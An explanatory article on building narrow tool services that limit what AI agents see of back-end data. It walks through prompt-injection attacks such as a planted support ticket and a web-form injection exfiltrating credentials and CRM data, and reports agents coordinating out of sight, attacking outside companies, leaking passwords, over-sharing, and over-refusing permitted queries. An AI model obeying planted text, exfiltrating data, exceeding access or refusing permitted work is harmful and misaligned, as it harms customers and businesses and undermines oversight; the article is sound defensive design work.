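# Narrow services between AI agents and back-end systems: design, guarantees and leaks

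## What an agent sees when it calls a tool

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal by calling tools, such as a database search or a payment function, and reading what they return. Companies connect agents to their back-end systems, which are the databases, internal interfaces and business applications that hold their data and carry out their transactions. The simplest connection gives the agent whole records. A narrow service is code between the agent and the back-end system that answers a few fixed questions, often with yes or no, and returns no records. It lets the agent do its job without seeing data the job does not require or text that could mislead it. How well this works depends on how developers write the service and how many questions a caller may ask, since answers that look harmless individually can together reveal data the service was meant to withhold.

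### The agent loop

A language model on its own only produces text. The application around it carries out actions such as opening a database or sending an email. The two work in a cycle called the agent loop, which *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes step by step.

When a customer asks a shop's support agent to refund order 88213, the application sends the model a list of messages, with the developer's standing instructions followed by the customer's request. It also sends a description of every available tool and its parameters. The model produces a string of tokens (fragments of words). The application uses the string's structure to tell whether it is a reply to the customer or a tool call, which is a request to run a particular tool with particular arguments. The application parses the call, and ordinary code determines whether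 to execute it; the model runs nothing itself. If the code executes the call, the application appends the result to the list as a new message and sends the whole list back to the model. The cycle repeats until the model produces a reply instead of a tool call.

A model's context is all the text it receives at a given step. Costa and colleagues write the model as a function M(h, T), which takes the message history h and the set of tools T and returns either a tool call or a final reply. In their basic design, the application only adds to h, so a record that the agent fetches at the second step remains in the input at every later step, long after it is needed. Some agents also keep a memory between sessions, so the record may outlast the conversation. Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025) warn in *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* that such agents can bring up sensitive data from an earlier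 session in a later one.

In the same notation, a tool takes the current state of the data and some arguments, and returns a new state and a string. The string goes into the context. The change of state is the tool's effect on the world, such as a row in a table or a message in somebody's inbox, and people outside the company may be able to observe it. The developer controls both the string and the change of state, because both pass through code the developer wrote.

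### One question, two tools

Suppose the shop refunds any order within 30 days of delivery unless it was a final sale. The developer can give the agent a broad tool, get_customer, which returns everything the shop has on file. Or the developer can give it a narrow one, refund_allowed, which applies the rule in code and returns the outcome. For an invented customer the two results might look like this:

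```
get_customer("C-20417")
{
  "customer_id":   "C-20417",
  "name":          "Marta Lindqvist",
  "email":         "m.lindqvist@example.com",
  "address":       "14 Quay Street",
  "card_last4":    "4482",
  "fraud_score":   0.71,
  "internal_note": "Third refund this year. No goodwill credit.",
  "orders": [
    { "order_id": "88213", "delivered": "2026-09-21",
      "final_sale": false, "total": 64.90,
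      "return_reason": "Zip broke on the second day" }
  ]
}

refund_allowed("88213")
true
```

The job needed only two of those fields, the delivery date and the final-sale flag, and only the rule had to read them. The rest is surplus, and it exposes more than the values. The field name fraud_score reveals that the shop rates its customers for fraud, even if the field is empty. The internal note was written by one employee for other employees. An agent that has seen the identifier C-20417 can enter that number, or the next one up, into any other tool that accepts a customer number. Error messages can also leak information. When a query fails, a carelessly built tool passes the database's own message into the context, sometimes with the names of tables and columns in it. A tool that distinguishes "no such order" from "order belongs to another customer" also confirms that the order exists.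 The narrow tool can leak through error messages too, if its developer lets raw errors through.

Costa and colleagues call a task data independent if one fixed sequence of tool calls and one fixed reply would solve it whatever the database contained. Sending every customer the shop's opening hours is such a task, but the refund request is not, because an order delivered ten days ago and one delivered ninety days ago need different replies. The agent therefore needs some information from the database to answer the request, and one of two values is enough.

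### Two dangers

Once Marta Lindqvist's record is in the context, any later output of the model may leak confidential data from it, whether in the reply to the customer, the arguments of the next tool call or the text of an email. *Guarding the Agentic Conversation* (Joseph, Venkit and colleagues, 2026), a Salesforce research post, opens with an incident in which an assistant called Muse, during testing, gave out strangers' bank balances in a chat about fishing. An output filter can catch some of these leaks, but it has to recognise the data in whatever form the model gives it. For example, the model can reveal the result of a fraud score of 0.71 by telling the customer, "I'm afraid your account has been flagged".

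The other danger is that text stored in the back end can steer the agent. In an attack called prompt injection, someone plants text in data that the model will read, and the model takes it for an instruction. This can happen because of how the application builds the context. Each message has a role (system, user, assistant or tool), but the application joins them all into one string, so only more text separates a developer's order from a sentence in a database field. Zhang and colleagues compare this with ordinary computers, which keep programs and data in the same memory and where attackers have for decades passed data off as program. Model developers train their models to resist planted instructions, and vendors sell filters that look for them. Costa and colleagues class these defences as probabilistic because they lower the odds of an attack succeeding but don't guarantee that it will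 fail.

An attacker can reach the shop's agent through the return_reason field, which the customer fills in. Instead of a reason, she could write that a supervisor has already approved a refund of 640 euros and that the agent should issue it at once. If the agent complies, the shop loses money even though no confidential data has leaked. Costa and colleagues list other aims an attacker may have, including making the agent waste turns and call expensive tools.

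Their paper sorts tools by the data they return. In its example, a search of a corporate database returns confidential, trusted data, while a search of the public web returns public, untrusted data. A customer record is confidential but not fully trusted, because strangers wrote parts of it. An agent that reads one takes on both dangers in a single call. The combination is worse than either danger alone, because text planted in the record can instruct the agent to leak the confidential data.

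The value `true` cannot contain an instruction, and it discloses only one fact about one order. This is the basic argument for the narrow tool, but it applies only to what comes through that tool. The customer's message still reaches the model as free text, and so does the result of every other tool the developer has connected.

### A database that answered a support ticket

In July 2025 a team called General Analysis showed the two dangers working together in a set-up that many small software companies would recognise. The set-up connected Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, to Supabase, a company that provides databases for application developers. The connection used the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for offering tools to language models. Willison (2025) quotes the central parts of the team's report in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*.

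The attacker files a support ticket as an ordinary customer. The ticket contains instructions, addressed to the agent by name, to read a table called integration_tokens, which holds private access credentials, and to add the contents to the ticket as a new message. Later, a developer makes a routine request for Cursor's agent to list the latest support tickets. When the agent reads the ticket, the planted text enters its context. The agent queries the database through an account called service_role, which is exempt from row-level security, the database's rules about who may read which rows, so the query for the credentials succeeds. The agent writes the credentials into the table of support messages, and the attacker reads them by opening the ticket.

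Here a single set of tools gave the agent access to private data, exposed it to untrusted text, and let it send data out, a combination Willison calls the "lethal trifecta."

Supabase replied in September with *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025), which pointed out that nobody had reported an actual leak of a customer's data by this route. The case does prove that the attack was possible, but it does not show how often anyone has tried it. Supabase also objected that MCP does not bypass row-level security, while granting that the connection in this case ran with higher privileges. The two sides do not really disagree on this point, since the rules were in force but the agent's account was exempt from them.

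Supabase said it had wrapped query results in warnings telling the model not to follow commands inside them, tested the wrapping on weaker models that were easier to fool, and experimented with classifiers to spot dangerous content. It wrote that these measures "reduced risk but did not eliminate it", and advised keeping agents away from live customer data altogether. That advice is sound for a developer testing an application, but a shop can't follow it if its support agent has to handle real orders.

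Willison noted a simpler precaution: a read-only connection stops the agent from writing the stolen rows back into the ticket. The data may still leak in other ways. In September 2026 the security firm Zenity published an attack on Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for business agents, that did not require the agent to write to the database. *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the attacker hid instructions in a public web form whose entries flow straight into the customer records. When an agent later processed the entry, it looked up company names and deal sizes and sent them out through the domain name system, the internet's directory of addresses. The agent put the data inside the name of a web address, so merely looking up the address delivered the data to whoever ran the directory server for that name. Salesforce had a control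 meant to strip untrusted links from agents' output, but this route evaded it until the company fixed the flaw in August. Zenity's researchers stressed that they could have planted instructions to retrieve anything within reach of the agent's query tool.

A narrow service reduces that reach. An agent that has refund_allowed but no query tool might still read a malicious ticket and be deceived by it, but none of its calls would return a table of credentials.

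### Who might misuse the service

In both cases, the attacker is an outsider who never talks to the agent and only leaves text where the agent will find it. Costa and colleagues base their analysis on this kind of attacker and assume that the user's own messages are trustworthy. That assumption suits an office assistant working for an employee, but not the shop, where the user is anyone who opens the chat window.

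Such a user needs no hidden instructions and can simply ask about somebody else's order. Pixelworx's *AI Agents Don't Know Whose Data They're Looking At* describes a test from the summer of 2026 in which a developer built a fake storefront, gave an agent tools for looking up and cancelling orders, and asked it to do both to a stranger's order. With no ownership check in the tools, the most advanced model he tried refused every cancellation but carried out every lookup. A smaller model with openly available weights leaked less consistently. After the developer added a check in code, none of the three models leaked anything, and customers could still ask about their own orders. This is one person's small experiment, retold by a web agency that sells this kind of work, so the rates deserve little weight. It is more telling that the most advanced model refused the request that looked harmful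 but carried out the one that looked like customer service.

The agent's own mistakes can also expose data. Costa and colleagues observe that even when all their data is trustworthy, models misread what the user wants or make unnecessary calls. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding assistant that could not find its configuration file, so it collected all the computer's stored variables and exposed live passwords. By its own account, the assistant had been reading entire configuration files across ten sessions. A model's account of its own conduct is poor evidence, but get_customer encourages the same pattern, in which the agent needs one value and reads the whole file.

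An agent may also try to get access that nobody meant it to have. *Smart AI Agents and Data Security*, a short editorial by the database blogger way0utwest (2026), lists incidents from 2026 in which agents running on models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI got into the systems of outside organisations, some during security tests. He considers their behaviour unremarkable, like that of human intruders who find or guess a password and use it. The editorial relies on press reports and does not establish whether the agents were making mistakes or pursuing aims of their own. In either case, the shop should keep the database password with the service, where the agent cannot find it.

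### Three older principles

This reasoning predates language models. In 1972 David Parnas argued that each module of a program should hide one design decision from all the others, which may use the module only through a small fixed interface. He wanted programmers to be able to reorganise the data without rewriting everything that depends on it; he was not trying to keep the data secret. The shop can likewise extend its refund period to 60 days without changing the agent. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder supplied the security argument in 1975 with the principle of least privilege, which says that every program and every user should work with the smallest set of rights the job requires. It was one of eight design principles in their paper, and Zhang and colleagues argue for applying these to agents largely as they stand. In 1988 Norm Hardy described the confused deputy, using the example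 of a compiler that had permission to write to the directory where the system kept its billing records. A user named the billing file as the place for the compiler's debugging output, and the compiler overwrote it. The compiler had the right to write to that file although the user did not, and it had no way of telling on whose authority it was acting. The storefront agent that read out a stranger's order was in the same position, and refund_allowed would be too if it accepted any order number from anyone. Even a one-word answer about another customer's purchase is a disclosure, so the service has to check who is asking. It has to get the user's identity from the login session, because an order number or customer name supplied by the model may have come from the person trying to deceive it.

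## How developers build a narrow service around a back-end system

Building the refund_allowed service takes only ordinary programming. The developer decides what the agent must learn from the database and writes code that computes it. The developer then has to block other ways data could reach the agent, such as error messages and logs.

### From the decision to the code

Developers start from the decision the agent has to make. After a refund request, the support agent can issue the refund, decline it, or pass the customer to a member of staff. The service therefore needs three possible answers instead of the true or false shown earlier, because no rule settles every case. IBM gives similar advice in its guidance on tools for agents, mainly for reliability. It warns against tools that mirror database operations, such as odata_create(entity_set, payload), and recommends tools that match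 business actions, such as create_purchase_order(vendor, items, amount). IBM considers generic tools highly error-prone because the model has to infer what the business wants from table and field names.

The refund rule belongs in the service's code. A developer could put it in the agent's instructions instead, but then the model would need the delivery date and the final-sale flag, and a persistent customer could try to argue it out of the rule. The whole service might look like this:

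```
def refund_allowed(order_id, session):
    try:
        order = orders_db.fetch_one(
            "SELECT delivered, final_sale, total FROM orders "
            "WHERE order_id = ? AND customer_id = ?",
            order_id, session.customer_id)
        if order is None or order.final_sale:
            return "no"
        if order.delivered is None or order.total > 500:
            return "staff"
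        return "yes" if days_since(order.delivered) <= 30 else "no"
    except Exception as error:
        private_log.write(error)
        return "staff"
```

The model supplies only order_id. The application supplies session, which identifies the logged-in customer and which the model cannot see or change. Google's *AuthServices* describes a ready-made version of this step in the company's MCP Toolbox for Databases, which offers database queries to agents as tools. When a developer marks a parameter as authenticated, the Toolbox replaces its value with a field from the customer's login token, a signed record issued by the login system. The Toolbox can also reject any call that lacks a valid token. The shop would need more than that check, because it proves that somebody has logged in but not that order 88213 is theirs.

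The model should choose as few inputs as possible. If the customer opens the chat from the page of a particular order, the application can supply the order number too, so the model has nothing left to fill in. Where the model does supply a value, the service should check its format before using it. AWS's *Secure agent tool usage* says developers commonly make the mistake of validating what users type but not what the model generates, because they assume the model's output will be well formed.

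The service returns a typed answer, whose possible values the developer fixes in advance, such as true or false, a number, or one item from a list. The sample below compares the service with a tool that returns the order record. In the sample, order 90017 belongs to someone else, and the database fails during the last request.

```
BEFORE
get_order("88213")  { "customer_id": "C-20417", "delivered": "2026-09-21",
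                      "final_sale": false, "total": 64.90,
                      "return_reason": "Zip broke on the second day" }
get_order("90017")  Error: order belongs to customer C-31188
get_order("88213")  Error: no table "orders_eu" on host db-3.internal

AFTER
refund_allowed("88213")  "yes"
refund_allowed("90017")  "no"
refund_allowed("88213")  "staff"
```

A stranger's order gets the same "no" as an order that does not exist or is too old. The query makes this easy because it searches for the order number and the customer number together. Someone else's order produces no row, just as an invented number does, and the rest of the code has nothing to tell them apart by. (The two cases should also take about equally long, since a difference in delay can reveal what the answer hides.)

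IBM's general guidance on errors instead recommends separate codes for "resource not found" and "permission denied", with a hint on how to fix the call, so that the agent can correct itself on the next turn. That makes sense for purchase orders inside a company, but a clinic that used separate codes would confirm to any caller who its patients are. With a single reply for both errors, a customer who mistypes her own order number also gets "no", so the agent's instructions should tell it to have her check the number before it turns her away.

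IBM and AWS agree that developers should keep stack traces, the lists of program steps that led to a failure, out of the error text the agent receives. AWS also tells them to leave out internal addresses and details of the database's structure. The code above writes the error to a private log and returns "staff". The tool's description needs the same care, because it enters the model's context and a customer may persuade the model to repeat it. "Checks whether the logged-in customer may have a refund for an order; returns yes, no or staff" is enough for the agent to choose the tool correctly. It leaves out the 500-euro threshold, which would show a dishonest customer how to avoid a human check.

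The database password stays in the service's own configuration, and the database account should be able to read only the columns the query uses. The private log needs the same protection as the database, because error text can contain pieces of records and an agent with a general file-reading tool could open the log. The service must be the only route to the data, since agents may find routes nobody planned. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how about 1,200 OpenAI agents in a test found an unsanctioned way to communicate, and how about 700 of them went on to attack the outside company Hugging Face.

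Planted text can convince an agent to call a payment tool even if the service has answered "no" or the agent never asked it. The payment tool therefore has to apply the same rule in its own code. AWS recommends checking every call against a written policy outside the model's reasoning, and holding risky operations until a person approves them. It also recommends limiting how often an agent may call a tool, because an injected instruction can set off a large number of calls before anyone reacts. It criticises companies that treat such limits only as a way to save money.

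### Sub-workflows, fixed queries and views

Several products let developers assemble such a service from ready-made parts. They differ in how much they allow back to the agent.

In n8n, a platform for automating business processes, a developer builds a workflow by connecting steps called nodes. The Call n8n Workflow Tool lets an agent start another workflow, called a sub-workflow, and get its output. The agent sees only that output. The developer can fill each input with a fixed value, data from the current workflow, or a value chosen by the model. For the shop, the customer number would come from the workflow and the order number from the model. n8n's documentation describes a schema for the inputs but none for the output, so the developer has to add a last step that reduces the result to "yes", "no" or "staff". If the sub-workflow instead ends with a database lookup, the agent receives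 the record.

According to the same documentation, when a workflow handles several items at once, most nodes process each item in turn, but a tool node always takes its data from the first. If a developer ran five customers' chats as one batch and filled in the customer number this way, the service would check all five orders against the first customer's account. The other four customers would get wrong answers, and any of them who asked about one of the first customer's orders would get an answer meant for that customer.

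KNIME, a data-analysis platform, limits the output more tightly. *Turn a workflow into a tool* divides a tool into a communication layer and a data layer. The communication layer sends the content of a table's first cell to the agent as a message. The data layer passes whole tables in and out of the workflow, and "the agent never inspects the data directly." The agent can therefore have one tool collect a thousand orders and another analyse them while it reads only a sentence about the result.

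The developer can still make mistakes with this separation in place. A single cell can hold any text, including a customer's return reason with an instruction planted in it. KNIME also automatically displays in the chat any chart that a tool workflow produces. That suits an analyst who is entitled to see the data, but in the shop, a customer could see a chart even though it never entered the agent's context.

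A fixed query is a simpler way to build the service. The developer writes a statement in SQL, the usual language for querying databases, and leaves gaps for the model to fill. A sample from the MCP Toolbox searches for hotels by name:

```
SELECT * FROM hotels WHERE name ILIKE '%' || $1 || '%';
```

The model can change only the value of $1, but the asterisk asks for every column, and the percent signs match any text before and after the name. If the model passes an empty name, the query returns every hotel that has a name. This does no harm in a hotel search, but the same pattern applied to a customer table would hand over the whole table. A fixed query becomes narrow only when the statement itself computes the answer:

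```
SELECT EXISTS (
  SELECT 1 FROM orders
  WHERE order_id = $1 AND customer_id = $2
    AND NOT final_sale AND delivered >= CURRENT_DATE - 30);
```

When $2 comes from the login token, this always returns a single true or false, even if the order is ineligible, missing or somebody else's. It can't return "staff", and rules with many exceptions soon become hard to read in this form.

The way a value enters the statement also matters. ScyllaDB's *MCP Toolbox for Databases* distinguishes ordinary parameters from template parameters. The database prepares the statement before it inserts an ordinary parameter, so it treats any SQL commands in an order number as part of the value. The Toolbox inserts a template parameter into the text before the statement is prepared, so the parameter can change what the statement does. Letting the model fill a template parameter therefore removes much of the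 protection of a fixed query. ScyllaDB advises developers to use template parameters only when the name of a table or column has to vary.

A restricted view is a stored query that looks like a table to its users but leaves out some columns or rows. The shop could offer its agent a view of orders with only the order number, delivery date and final-sale flag. Microsoft (2026) describes a server whose configuration file lists the tables, views and stored procedures (small programs kept in the database) that an agent may use, with the permissions for each. The model calls general tools such as read_records or aggregate_records instead of writing SQL, and Microsoft says a query builder turns each request into SQL fully deterministically.

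Views hide fields well, but they still return rows, so the agent would see the delivery date and have to apply the 30-day rule itself. Unless the view also filtered by customer, the agent could read the delivery dates of everybody's orders. Microsoft's simplified example also gives the role "anonymous" every permission on a table of customers, which is convenient for a first trial but dangerous in a shop. The same server can run a stored procedure, which could contain the refund rule and return one word. A company that already has general tools can also hide them from the agent, as IBM suggests, and show it only business-level tools built on top of them.

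### SafeAnswers

The idea of sending an answer in place of the data is older than agents built on language models. *openPDS* (de Montjoye, Shmueli and colleagues, 2014) is a complete early design for the metadata that phones collect, such as where the owner has been and whom she has called. Removing names from such data protects people poorly. Earlier work had found that four approximate points in place and time could be enough to pick out one person in a data set covering millions. De Montjoye and colleagues proposed leaving the data where it was and letting companies send questions to it, which they described as turning a hard anonymisation problem into a more tractable security problem.

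In the SafeAnswers design, each person has a personal data store, a server under her control that holds her metadata. For example, a music service might want to choose the next song according to what she is doing. It supplies a small program, called a SafeAnswers module, that runs inside her store. Before she installs it, she sees the question it answers, examples of possible answers and the sensors it uses. The module runs in a sandbox, which restricts what a program can reach, and it can read only the data sources it declared. It works out the next song and passes the title to the store's front end, which validates the answer and sends it to the music service, while the location readings and call records stay in the store.

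The module does the same job as refund_allowed, but the shop owns the data and writes its own service, while the music company writes the module and may want to learn more than it needs. The company could write a module that encodes the listener's location in its choice of song, and every answer would still be a valid song title. de Montjoye and colleagues acknowledged that they had no automatic way to check what a module computes, and listed this as an open problem.

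De Montjoye and colleagues also acknowledged that even honest modules can leak sensitive information. Harmless answers can reveal it in combination, and a company can ask too often or pool its answers with another company's. Refusing a question can also reveal something. They suggested adding noise to answers, rejecting risky queries and watching for unusual patterns of requests, but left these ideas for later work. They also reported feedback from 21 participants in a mental-health study, 81% of whom said they would use the system in their own lives, but this does not measure how much the answers revealed.

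### The cost of fixed questions

A narrow service answers only the questions its developer foresaw. If a customer wants to exchange her coat for a larger size, refund_allowed doesn't help, and someone has to write, test and secure a new tool, exchange_allowed. Each addition lengthens the list of tools, and IBM warns that models are less reliable at choosing the right tool when the list is very long.

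The agent also can't accurately explain why the shop refused the customer, because it received only "no". If she asks, it may invent a plausible reason. The service could return a reason from a fixed list, such as "too late" or "final sale", but every extra reason discloses more of the record.

The agent also can't notice a mistake in the rule. Suppose the developer counted the 30 days from dispatch instead of delivery. An agent with the full record might see that the parcel arrived three weeks ago and question the refusal, but one that uses refund_allowed would pass on the wrong "no" to every affected customer. The shop would learn of the error only from complaints or from staff who check the answers against the records.

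*Access control for AI agents on Rails*, from the software consultancy Evil Martians, describes Ocean, an assistant inside the company's own staffing and finance application. The company decided that a tool for every question would cost too much, so it let Ocean run any read-only SQL query. Then it moved its peer reviews into the same application, and the chief executive asked whether Ocean now exposed them. Using a demonstration data set, the team asked Ocean, without any trick, for all active reviews, including the comments and scores. Ocean returned them and added a column of reviewers' names that nobody had requested. The application's usual access rules still worked, but Ocean's queries bypassed them by going straight to the database.

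Removing raw SQL would have left "a much less useful assistant", because employees asked unpredictable questions, such as which projects two people had worked on at the same time. Restricted views would have meant writing the company's access rules a second time, in another language. The team managed to generate a tool for each rule automatically, but this produced a long list of tools and machinery that was harder to audit than the rules it was meant to protect, and the team deleted most of it.

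Their eventual solution checks every query against the application's own access rules. A table's policy states which rows the current user may see and which columns Ocean may show. Ocean can still run free-form SQL on tables that are open to the whole company. If a query touches a restricted table, the code rejects it and directs Ocean to a more limited tool that applies the row and column rules. Ocean cannot access tables without a policy. When the team repeated the original test, the tool returned only the permitted details of two reviews, and the comments and scores never entered the context.

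This protection had drawbacks. In one example, a question that combined reviews with project history took six tool calls, where a single SQL query had been enough before. Ocean also became too cautious for a time. When a user asked for all reviews under way in the company, it replied that it had no tool for that, although it could have listed the ones the user was allowed to see. The team fixed this by explaining in the prompt that "all" means everything visible to the user. A policy that omits its list of columns still exposes every column by default, so if a developer later added a salary column to such a table, Ocean could show it.

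Ocean's design suits employees who ask unpredictable questions and have a legitimate interest in most of the data. It suits the shop less well, because strangers there ask the same few questions. The permitted columns would also include text that customers wrote, so an instruction planted there would still reach the model.

Access rules for rows and columns can hide or show a score, but they cannot express a condition such as "show an average only if it covers at least ten people", as DAPLab, a research group at Columbia University, pointed out in June 2026. DAPLab's alternative, Data Flow Control, rewrites each query so that the database enforces such conditions while it runs. Evil Martians had rejected a query rewriter of their own because they did not want privacy to depend on such home-made code. DAPLab reports almost no loss of speed, with running time rising from 100 milliseconds to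 100.11 in its example. The system cannot yet track data that an agent copies into an intermediate table and reads back later.

DAPLab also tested whether a language model could do the checking instead. It gave two leading models a tax rule, a query and the query's results, and asked whether the query broke the rule. Each setting used ten queries, five of which broke the rule. No setting scored above 50%, the score expected from guessing, and one model reached 50% by rejecting every query. The test was small and DAPLab has its own system to promote, but the result supports keeping the refund rule and the ownership check in ordinary code.

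### Flaws in the boundary itself

All of this assumes that the service does what its developer intended and that nobody can change it without authorisation. Three security notices about n8n from the summer of 2026 show how that assumption can fail.

A workflow in n8n often needs credentials, such as a database password or a payment provider's key, and n8n checks whether the person editing the workflow may use them. A workflow can also run a sub-workflow, which the developer either selects from the database or pastes as a complete definition into an Execute Sub-workflow node. In July n8n published an advisory, which Corgea's *n8n* reproduces, saying that the check covered only credentials listed at the top level of a node and missed those inside a pasted definition. Someone with permission to edit a shared workflow could therefore paste in a definition that named another person's credential.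 The definition passed the checks both when the editor saved it and when it ran, and the editor could then use the credential or send it elsewhere.

The attack worked only if the company had switched on workflow sharing and the attacker had explicit editing rights and knew the credential's ID number. GitLab's *n8n* (2026) rates the flaw's severity at 9.9 out of 10, while VulnCheck rates it at 7.2. Part of the gap may arise because VulnCheck used a newer version of the scoring system, which has a separate entry for preconditions. n8n released corrected versions. For companies that could not update at once, it suggested temporary measures such as sharing workflows only with trusted people and restricting outgoing connections, but warned that these would not remove the risk entirely.

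Six weeks later, OSV's *CVE-2026-85166* (2026) recorded that n8n also failed to check pasted definitions in other nodes, including the Workflow Tool node, through which agents call sub-workflows. An attacker who lacks a credential can save an altered workflow and wait for someone who holds it to run the workflow. The sub-workflow then obtains the secret and can send it to the attacker. n8n is again a confused deputy, using one person's authority to carry out another person's instructions.

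Neither flaw involved a mistake by a language model. In the shop, an employee with editing rights could have put such a definition in the refund workflow and taken the payment provider's key, while the agent kept receiving a harmless "yes" or "no". The third notice, OSV's *GHSA-x5vx-c2c8-m3w9* (2026), reports that a user with read-only access to a project could gain further privileges by chatting with an agent that had permission to run nodes. A developer who builds refund_allowed on such a platform therefore has to restrict editing of the workflow as strictly as read access to the database, and install the platform's security updates promptly.

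Documentation and case reports like these show that developers can build narrow services with existing products, and they identify specific ways the services fail. They are poor evidence of how often the services fail, because an advisory appears only when somebody finds a flaw and reports it. They also contain little evidence about how well agents work with such services. Evil Martians come closest to measuring this. In one of their tests, they plant a secret value in a forbidden table and ask Ocean to print the table. The test fails if the secret appears in the answer or if Ocean even tries to query the table with raw SQL. They have fourteen tests of this kind and another set of 50 cases, but their article gives no pass rates.

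## When the service itself uses a model to read the data

The refund rule so far needs only a date, a flag and a price, which ordinary code can compare. Suppose the shop adds a requirement that staff handle any complaint that mentions an injury. A customer may have written "the zip took the skin off my thumb" in the return_reason field. A search for the word "injury" would miss that sentence and wrongly flag "no injury, just a bad zip". The service therefore needs a language model to read the text, and an instruction planted in the text can mislead that model just as it could mislead the agent.

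### Two models in place of one

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, April 2023) divides the work between two models. The design is meant to let an assistant add tasks from an email to a to-do list without obeying instructions planted by an attacker. A privileged model takes instructions from trusted sources, mainly the user, and chooses the actions. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads any text that might contain an injection. The controller, which is ordinary code, stores what the quarantined model writes and gives the privileged model only a name for that text.

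Such a name is an opaque variable. Costa and colleagues set out the mechanics. When a tool returns a value, the code picks a new name, stores the value under it, and adds only the name to the agent's context. If the agent later uses the name in a tool call, the code puts the value back just before it runs the tool. The shop's agent could forward a complaint like this:

```
forward_to_staff(team="safety", text=#get_order_0.return_reason)
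```

The safety team receives the complaint word for word, although it never entered the agent's context. An instruction planted in the complaint cannot change which tool the agent calls or which team it names, but it can still corrupt the text the quarantined model returns. If the agent had asked that model for a summary, for example, the instruction could have made it return an empty one.

Opaque variables are enough only when the agent can choose its next step without the hidden value. Here it can't, because the complaint determines whether the agent issues a refund or calls in staff. An agent that can't see a value it needs may guess. In one of Costa and colleagues' tests, an agent had to find the price of a New Year's gift but could not see the descriptions of the bank transactions, so it chose the only payment dated 1 January. The guess was right, but a shop would not want its agent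 to guess whether a complaint mentions an injury.

### How FIDES labels data

FIDES (Flow Integrity Deterministic Enforcement System), which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, lets an agent learn a little about a hidden value under fixed rules. Every piece of data carries a label with two parts. Integrity is either trusted (T) or untrusted (U), and confidentiality is either public (L, for low) or secret (H, for high). When the system combines two pieces of data, the result takes the more restrictive value of each part:

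```
(T, H) ⊔ (U, L) = (U, H)
```

A text based on a secret staff note and a public web page is therefore both secret and untrusted. Labels can also list people. If A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may read a text made from both. An integrity label lists everyone who might have written the data, so if these were lists of possible writers, the combined label would include all four people.

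A model's output takes the combined label of everything in its input, because nobody can reliably trace which parts influenced it. One untrusted sentence in the context therefore makes every later tool call untrusted. Before each call, ordinary code checks the labels against a policy. One basic policy permits a consequential action, such as a payment, only if the call and its arguments are trusted. Another permits a call to send data out only if everyone with access to the destination is allowed to read that data. The second policy would not stop an injection from steering the agent, but it limits what the agent could leak.

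FIDES checks each field of a result separately and hides only the values that would make the context's label more restrictive, which keeps the context usable. The agent has two tools for working with the hidden values, which are stored in variables. The first, inspect, puts a variable's content into the context together with its label. The second, query_llm, sends a question and one or more variables to a quarantined model and stores the reply in a new variable. The agent specifies the form of the reply, and constrained decoding enforces it by letting the model generate only tokens that fit.

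The form becomes part of the label. Costa and colleagues order the forms by how much information each can carry:

```
bool  ⊑  enum["a", "b", "c"]  ⊑  string
```

A Boolean (true or false) can hold the least information, a choice from a fixed list can hold more, and free text can hold the most, enough for a whole instruction or customer record.

### One refund request, step by step

Since FIDES trusts the user's messages, suppose that a member of the shop's staff, rather than the customer, asks the agent to settle Marta Lindqvist's request and email her the result. Because the agent will write to her, the developer labels the conversation as trusted and readable by Marta and the staff. FIDES would divide her record like this:

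| Field | Integrity | Permitted readers | What the agent receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| delivered, final_sale, total | trusted | Marta, staff | the values |
| return_reason | untrusted | Marta, staff | a variable, because Marta wrote the text |
| fraud_score, internal_note | trusted | staff | variables, because Marta may not read them |

The agent then makes these calls:

```
get_order("88213")
query_llm(prompt="Does this text report an injury?",
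          input=#get_order_0.return_reason, output="bool")
inspect(#query_llm_0)        false
issue_refund("88213")
```

The call to query_llm gives the agent only the name #query_llm_0. The value behind it has the label "untrusted, bool", and inspect brings that value, `false`, into the context. The order is recent, it was not a final sale, and the complaint mentions no injury, so the agent issues the refund. If the answer had been `true`, the agent would have passed the request to staff.

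A strict version of the first policy would block the refund because the context now contains an untrusted value. Costa and colleagues propose a looser policy that accepts untrusted values if they are Booleans. Suppose Marta's complaint contains the planted claim that a supervisor has approved 640 euros. The claim may cause the quarantined model to give a wrong answer, but that model cannot make payments and can only return `true` or `false`. The planted text can at most affect which of two next steps follows, and the shop has planned for both. Costa and colleagues put its influence at one bit of information and judge that a Boolean alone is unlikely to lead to an injection.

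A single wrong bit can still be expensive. A customer who gets the model to wrongly answer `false` to the question above avoids the staff check and receives an ordinary refund. If the question had been "Does this text justify a refund after 30 days?", a customer who forced a `true` could gain the price of the order. The developer therefore has to choose questions whose wrong answers do little harm, and keep the date and ownership checks inside issue_refund. Experiments described later test how often planted text produces wrong answers.

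Treating untrusted data as trusted in this way is called endorsement. Treating secret data as public is called declassification, and refund_allowed already does this when it reads a confidential record and releases one word. FIDES can apply its ordering of forms to both. But a policy that releases one Boolean about a secret does not by itself stop the agent from requesting another.

### Explicit secrecy

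The formal guarantee behind FIDES is called explicit secrecy. To define it, take two copies of the shop's data, d₁ and d₂, that agree on everything public but may differ in their secrets, written d₁ =_L d₂. Let σ be the agent's state and m the latest message. As the agent runs, it takes a series of steps, and the function g describes what those particular steps do to the data. The pair (σ, m) satisfies explicit secrecy if:

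```
for every d₁, whenever (σ, m, d₁) →*_g (σ′, m′, d₁′),
then for every d₂ with d₁ =_L d₂:   g(d₁) =_L g(d₂)
```

If someone repeated the same steps on data that differed only in its secrets, the public part of the result would be the same. Copying Marta's fraud score to a public page would break this rule, because different scores would produce different pages.

Explicit secrecy compares the effects of the same steps, so it leaves out what an observer can infer from the steps the agent chose. Suppose the agent emails the coat's manufacturer a fixed warning, "Please check batch 17", whenever a confidential complaint mentions an injury. Runs with an injury send the same email whatever else the complaint contains, and other runs send nothing, so both satisfy explicit secrecy. Yet the manufacturer learns from the email that a customer has reported an injury. Costa and colleagues acknowledge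 these indirect flows. They also exclude side channels such as timing and the length of network packets.

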